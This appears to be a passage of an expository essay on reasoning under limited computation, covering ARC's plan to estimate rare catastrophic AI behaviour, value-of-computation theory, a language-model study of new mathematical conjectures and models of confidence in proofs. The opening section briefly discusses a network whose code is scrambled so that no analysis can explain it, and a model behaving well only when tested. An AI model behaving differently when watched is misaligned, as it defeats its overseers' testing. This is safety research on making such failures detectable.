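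ARC cares about trained networks because it wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. If this happens once in a billion uses, testing will probably never reveal it, and training that relies on samples cannot correct it. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which multiply to 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this figure. Developers could then train the system to make the estimate smaller. But the estimate depends on the presumption of independence. If the failures always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million.

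### Doubts about the programme

A researcher who spent about three months at ARC objected that statistical and logical reasoning do not belong in one formalism. Simple assumptions such as independence often work well for both primes and real-world data, but that does not mean a single theory explains both. Whether independence holds for a given circuit is also an ordinary mathematical question, which someone has to settle case by case. On this view, the twin prime argument uses a statistical model alongside some number theory without merging them.

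The same researcher later withdrew the general objection because of the no-coincidence conjecture. A circuit might always output 0 because its last step tests consequences of the Riemann hypothesis and the hypothesis is true. Another might contain a part that behaves like a random function, which makes a certain output very unlikely. Explaining surprising circuits in general requires both kinds of reason, sometimes for the same circuit. The researcher still expects any fully general method to fail on unprovable truths and cryptography, and thinks ARC would learn more from studying particular systems.

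ARC now builds estimators for one kind of computation at a time. It acknowledges that cryptography poses a problem. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, no analysis of the finished weights could explain it. ARC proposes to record the network's structure during training, before anything can hide it. It does not yet know what form the record should take, but one idea is a series of programs that reproduce the network, from a short, slow one that repeats the training to longer, faster ones. ARC concedes that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

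Another former member of ARC, who left in January 2025, doubted that anyone could say what an explanation has to cover. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains it further. But if an explanation can assume such facts, it might also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, which is what needs explaining. Trying to explain everything could be just as bad. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both, and the search for the best explanation might be taken up with rediscovering gravity.

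ARC has since changed its position on both points. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to take facts for granted only when they come from outside data. For instance, a good estimator should estimate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning more accurately than playing out games would. The explanation no longer has to include unstructured details, because the estimator handles them by computing for longer. When accepting facts about the data, ARC prefers simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The statement "this model always behaves well" is not simple in this sense, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

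This answers the objection in principle but makes the task larger, and ARC has not yet done it for any trained network of realistic size. Its leaders think surprising behaviour in networks very likely has an explanation. They give less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation won't be much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

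## Choosing which computation to do next

A heuristic estimator works with whatever arguments someone gives it. Mathematicians also have to choose what to try next, such as another special case, a search for a counterexample or a new attempt at a proof. Savage's question about the effort of thinking applies to each choice.

Good approached the problem through computer chess. The position on the board already determines the result of perfect play, so a player who thinks for ten minutes learns nothing new about the outside world. But her probability that a certain move wins may rise from 0.5 to 0.9. In a 1977 paper, Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone *dynamic*. For example, the probability that a particular large number is prime doubles when someone notices that the number is odd.

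According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), J. E. Matheson and Good independently proposed in 1968 that computations be chosen by how much they are expected to improve the final decision. Good wanted to use this method to control a chess program's search. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their computations optimally before they act.

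### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general definition in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. Let b be the reasoner's present beliefs, and let U(a, b) be the expected payoff of action a given those beliefs. If a plan takes N computations at a cost of c each, and leads to beliefs B, then

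value of the plan = E[maxₐ U(a, B)] − maxₐ U(a, b) − c × E[N].

Here E is the average over the possible results, and maxₐ is the maximum over actions. If no result could change the choice of action, the first two terms are equal, so the plan costs money and has no benefit.

About 1 in 230 numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. If a random number of that size has no factor of 2, 3, 5 or 7, the probability that it is prime rises by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6, to about 1.9%. Suppose that accepting the number as prime scores +1 if it is prime and −10 if it is composite, while rejecting it scores 0. Accepting is then worthwhile only if one's credence that the number is prime is above 10/11, or about 91%.

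The reasoner can run rounds of the Miller–Rabin test. Each round picks a number at random and uses it to check a condition that every prime satisfies. An odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks. Failing a round therefore proves that the number is composite, and passing one multiplies the odds on "prime" by at least 4. The table counts each pass as exactly 4. (Most composites of this size pass far less often, so a pass is really much stronger evidence.)

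| Rounds planned | Credence if it passes them all | Best choice then | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Reject | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | Reject | 0 |
| 5 | 95% | Accept | 0.009 |
| 6 | 99% | Accept | 0.017 |
| 10 | 99.995% | Accept | 0.019 |

With five rounds, the reasoner gains 1 if the number is prime, which has probability 0.0190. She loses 10 if it is composite and passes every round, which has probability 0.981/4⁵, or about 0.00096. Her expected gain before counting the rounds is therefore 0.0190 − 10 × 0.00096, or about 0.0094. She can stop at the first failure, so she runs 1.4 rounds on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each round reduces her payoff by less than about 0.0067.

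A single round has no value on its own, because the reasoner would reject the number whatever the result. If she looked only one step ahead, she would therefore never start. Hay and colleagues call this one-step rule *myopic* and prove that whenever it leads to a computation, the best plan also includes one. However, the rule often stops too early. Stopping is certainly right if the rule would stop now and in every state that further computing could lead to. That condition fails here, because after four passes a fifth round is worth about 0.41.

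Suppose each round subtracts 0.001 from the payoff. The best plan is to continue until the number fails or has passed ten rounds. This plan has a net value of about 0.0175. After ten passes, an eleventh round would add less than 0.001 in expected value, and so would every later round, so the reasoner can stop.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the best plan's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing for certain whether the number is prime would be worth 0.019, so the limit here is 19 rounds, while the best plan uses 1.5 on average.

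This limit applies only to the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal chance. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds on 2/3, and each failure halves them. If simulations take little computation, it is best to keep simulating whenever the odds are even, and there is a 4/9 chance that they will be even again after two more simulations. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, apparently a slip.) This can happen any number of times in a row, so even an ideal reasoner will occasionally use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

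The best computation to do next also depends on the other options available. In another of their examples, option A is equally likely to pay 1.5 or −1.5, option B is equally likely to pay 1.75 or 0.25, and finding out what each one pays costs 0.2. The reasoner should investigate A first if there is also a safe option that pays 0, but B first if the safe option pays 1. No fixed ranking of computations gives the right answer in both cases.

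The *blinkered* rule is a better approximation than the myopic rule. It looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one option at a time. It would find the ten-round plan. In tests with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the other rules. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because soon no single computation could change its choice.

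### Shortcuts and early stopping

Some computations are useful even though they leave the relevant credence unchanged. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give the example of a secret number from 1 to 1,000, locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret number, but it cuts the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, proving a lemma can make the search for a proof of a conjecture feasible, even though the lemma may be equally likely to hold whether the conjecture is true or false.

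The order of the evidence also matters when processing it takes effort. Halpern and Pass point out that a reasoner should then stop once she is confident enough, and that this can make two people's beliefs diverge. Suppose two mathematicians start with credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in a conjecture. Each applies Bayes' rule correctly to every argument she reads, and stops once her credence is above 0.95 or below 0.05. The first argument triples the odds, and each of the next three divides them by 5. The first mathematician reaches 0.96 after one argument and stops. The second reads all four and ends at 0.02.

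### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Let d be the probability that a search for a counterexample would have succeeded if the conjecture were false, and let e be the probability that a search for a proof would have succeeded if it were true. Then:

- a failed search for a counterexample multiplies the odds on the conjecture by 1/(1 − d);
- a failed search for a proof multiplies them by 1 − e;
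- if both fail, the odds change by a factor of (1 − e)/(1 − d).

With d = 0.8 and e = 0.1, two failed searches raise the credence from 50% to 82%. If the proof search had been the more likely of the two to succeed, the same failures would have lowered the credence.

Even a vast search can have a d close to 0. Littlewood proved that a pattern in the primes has exceptions, but they lay beyond every number anyone had checked. A heuristic argument can help estimate d by predicting where counterexamples would be. For Euler's conjecture about fourth powers, such an argument predicted counterexamples so thinly spread that an unsuccessful search among small numbers should have been treated as weak evidence for the conjecture.

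The same applies to attempts at a construction. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. discusses whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A careless attempt usually gets stuck even on a complete chessboard, which has 12,988,816 coverings. Failure is therefore almost equally likely whether or not a covering exists, so each failed attempt has a weight of evidence close to 0.

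### How often published conjectures fail

The credence after a failed search also depends on the starting odds. If mathematicians' conjectures usually turn out to be true, a new one deserves a high credence before anyone tests it. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, offer some evidence about this from language models. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, most of which had appeared since February 2026, and used language models to filter out those that were not open, leaving 1,924. They then took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen papers.

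OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, with the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the ones still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained. Each later model received the earlier attempts. The results were:

| | Entered | Counterexample proposed | Proof proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| Second pass | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| Third pass | 92 | 6 | 11 |
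| Total | 200 | 70 (35%) | 55 (27.5%) |

The remaining 75 conjectures (37.5%) were unresolved. A new instance of the same model, rather than an expert, reviewed each proposed solution and accepted 84% of them, but it may miss the same errors as the first. If the reviews were right, and the model accepted counterexamples and proofs at about the same rate, at least 29% of the conjectures were false as written, at least 23% were true, and the rest could be either.

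These figures probably overstate how often mathematicians' real beliefs fail. Many of the counterexamples, such as a single-point graph and the one-element group, exploited a missing condition that may have been taken for granted. Reviewing models classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as standard examples that any specialist would try.

The conjectures in the sample are also new, and perhaps nobody had seriously tried to refute some of them, so the figures are weak evidence about Goldbach's conjecture, which has survived centuries of attempts. The 125 with proposed solutions are not typical either, since the models presumably resolved the easiest ones first, and a counterexample is often easier to find than a proof.

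The three passes fit the rule for failed searches. The first pass found counterexamples to 24.5% of the conjectures, the second to 12.7% and the third to 6.5%. Counterexamples made up about 60% of the proposed solutions in the first two passes, but only 6 of 17 in the third. A conjecture that survives two searches seems more likely to be true, although 17 cases is a small sample and each pass used a different model.

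Apparent progress was a poor guide to where to search next. Unresolved attempts in the third pass typically contained eight proved intermediate statements, and they seemed close to a solution when Jenne and colleagues read them. But in earlier passes, attempts that proved more statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass. The failed attempts may still have made later work easier, because 7 of the 11 proofs from the third pass built on them.

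### How confidence spreads through a proof

A reader checking a proof has to decide which steps deserve attention. If, on average, one step in a thousand contains an error that she misses, a proof of 700 steps is more likely than not to contain at least one such error. Yet mathematicians are often nearly certain of long proofs.

In *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) look for an explanation in how the steps depend on one another. They analysed 48 proofs written with Coq, a program that checks every step, and five from human texts, including Euclid's *Elements* and Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. They turned each proof into a network linking every claim to the claims it depends on. The *Elements* has 174,597 claims in the Coq version and 475 in the human one.

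Their model of a reader works as follows:

1. Mark each claim as believed with a fixed probability, such as 0.75.
2. Pick a claim and reconsider it in the light of its neighbours, which are the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. Let ε be the reader's error rate for a single inference. Each believed neighbour favours the claim by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, and each disbelieved one counts against it by the same factor.
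3. Repeat until the reader has considered each claim ten times on average. Her credence in a claim is the share of the time she believes it.

Support therefore also flows backwards, from a conclusion to its premises, as in Pólya's pattern. Viteri and DeDeo call this *abduction*.

As the error rate falls, the average credence rises sharply from near 1/2 to near certainty. This has been compared to a phase transition in physics, such as a metal becoming magnetic as it cools. In a simple chain of claims, influence is multiplied by 1 − 2ε at each step, where ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 10%, only about 11% of the influence remains after ten steps. But if the number of separate routes between claims grows by about a quarter each step, the extra routes roughly make up for the loss.

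Real proofs have many such routes because they reuse a few claims very often. With an error rate of 1%, most of the theorems reached a credence above 99%, higher than the reader's confidence in a single inference. Wiles's theorem reached only 94%. Viteri and DeDeo say this is partly because his text, like other proofs written for human readers, does not mention common lemmas every time it uses them.

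The networks also contain *modules*, groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest. A reader can become sure of one module while still doubting the others. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that mistakes at the bottlenecks between modules are more serious than mistakes inside a module, which are often easy to repair. A reader with limited time therefore has a reason to check the bottlenecks first.

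More confidence in one direction of reasoning can lower the final credence. For the four-colour theorem, with 90% confidence in each deductive step, raising the confidence in backward inferences increases the final credence until that confidence reaches about 99%. Beyond that, the final credence falls, because an occasional doubt about the theorem spreads down to the premises, which can then no longer correct it.

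I find this a convincing account of how certainty can arise, but it does not show that the certainty is justified. The rule treats belief and disbelief alike, so rejecting every claim is as stable as accepting every claim, and the outcome depends on the reader's initial bias towards belief. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a proof with a logical error might produce the same sudden confidence. Testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs for comparison.

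### When the useful computation is missing

The value of a computation can rank only the computations that the reasoner has thought of. Asvin G. takes up this limitation in a model of how mathematicians work. The mathematician has a network of credences in statements and their logical relations, and repeats a loop:

1. Look for a side question whose answer would shift her credence in the main conjecture, such as whether a special case holds.
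2. Try to settle the side question by proof or calculation.
3. Update the network and choose again.

She stops when she settles the conjecture, or starts working on its negation if her credence falls low enough. Asvin G. gives no rule for the updates, but mentions Gowers's suggestion that they are broadly Bayesian.

In this loop, a computation's value depends on how much it shifts beliefs rather than how much it improves a decision. In the primality example, the first Miller–Rabin round removes about 27% of the uncertainty about the number on average, by the standard measure of information. A reasoner seeking information would therefore run it, although the myopic rule assigns it no value. The drawback of seeking information is that some of it may never affect what the reasoner does.

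The mathematician makes no progress on the damaged chessboard while her only available computations are domino placements. Colouring the squares in the usual way gives her another computation, counting the squares of each colour. The two missing corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the count shows that dominoes cannot cover the board.

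Leonhard Euler did something similar for the seven bridges of Königsberg. People had tried many routes without finding one that crossed every bridge exactly once. Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, unless the route ends there, so only the pieces where the route starts or ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four pieces of land had an odd number, so no such route exists.

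Asvin G. argues that the mathematician should suspect she lacks a concept when none of the side questions shifts her credence much. Failed searches can therefore be evidence about her methods even when they are not evidence about the conjecture. But his account is informal, and he does not specify how many failures should prompt the search for a new concept or how to estimate the value of looking for one.

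### The cost of choosing

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, as is deciding whether to work it out, and so on without end. Savage feared that this regress might lead to paradox.

Hay and colleagues use rules such as the blinkered rule to stop the regress of computing which computation to do next. Their value formula leaves out the resources used to apply the rule. For one simple type of problem, finding the best plan for choosing computations takes time proportional to 1/c², where c is the penalty for each computation. They recommend finding this plan only when each computation uses a lot of resources or the decision is critical.

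Halpern and Pass have the reasoner choose a complete algorithm at the start. Their model can penalize an algorithm for its running time, including time spent deciding what to compute, and even for the difficulty of finding it. In their example, someone wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. If the number is hard to test and the person has no computer, passing is often best. But the model has no penalty for the act of choosing an algorithm. The choice also depends on beliefs about how long each algorithm takes and how often it is right, which are uncertain for the same reason as the primality of the number.

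The other approaches stop the regress by following a fixed procedure or by relying on judgment. Jenne and colleagues decided in advance to try a cheaper model first and use stronger ones only on what remained. Viteri and DeDeo's reader makes a set number of visits to the claims, in no planned order. Asvin G.'s mathematician uses her experience to judge which questions look promising. A logical inductor also follows a fixed schedule, but the computing needed to run its market would cost far more than almost any bet is worth.

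A reasoner who stops at any of these points may miss the best plan, but her average loss is limited. In the primality example, perfect knowledge would gain her 0.019 on average. Thinking, including thinking about what to think about, can't gain her more than that, so she loses at most that much on average by rejecting the number immediately.
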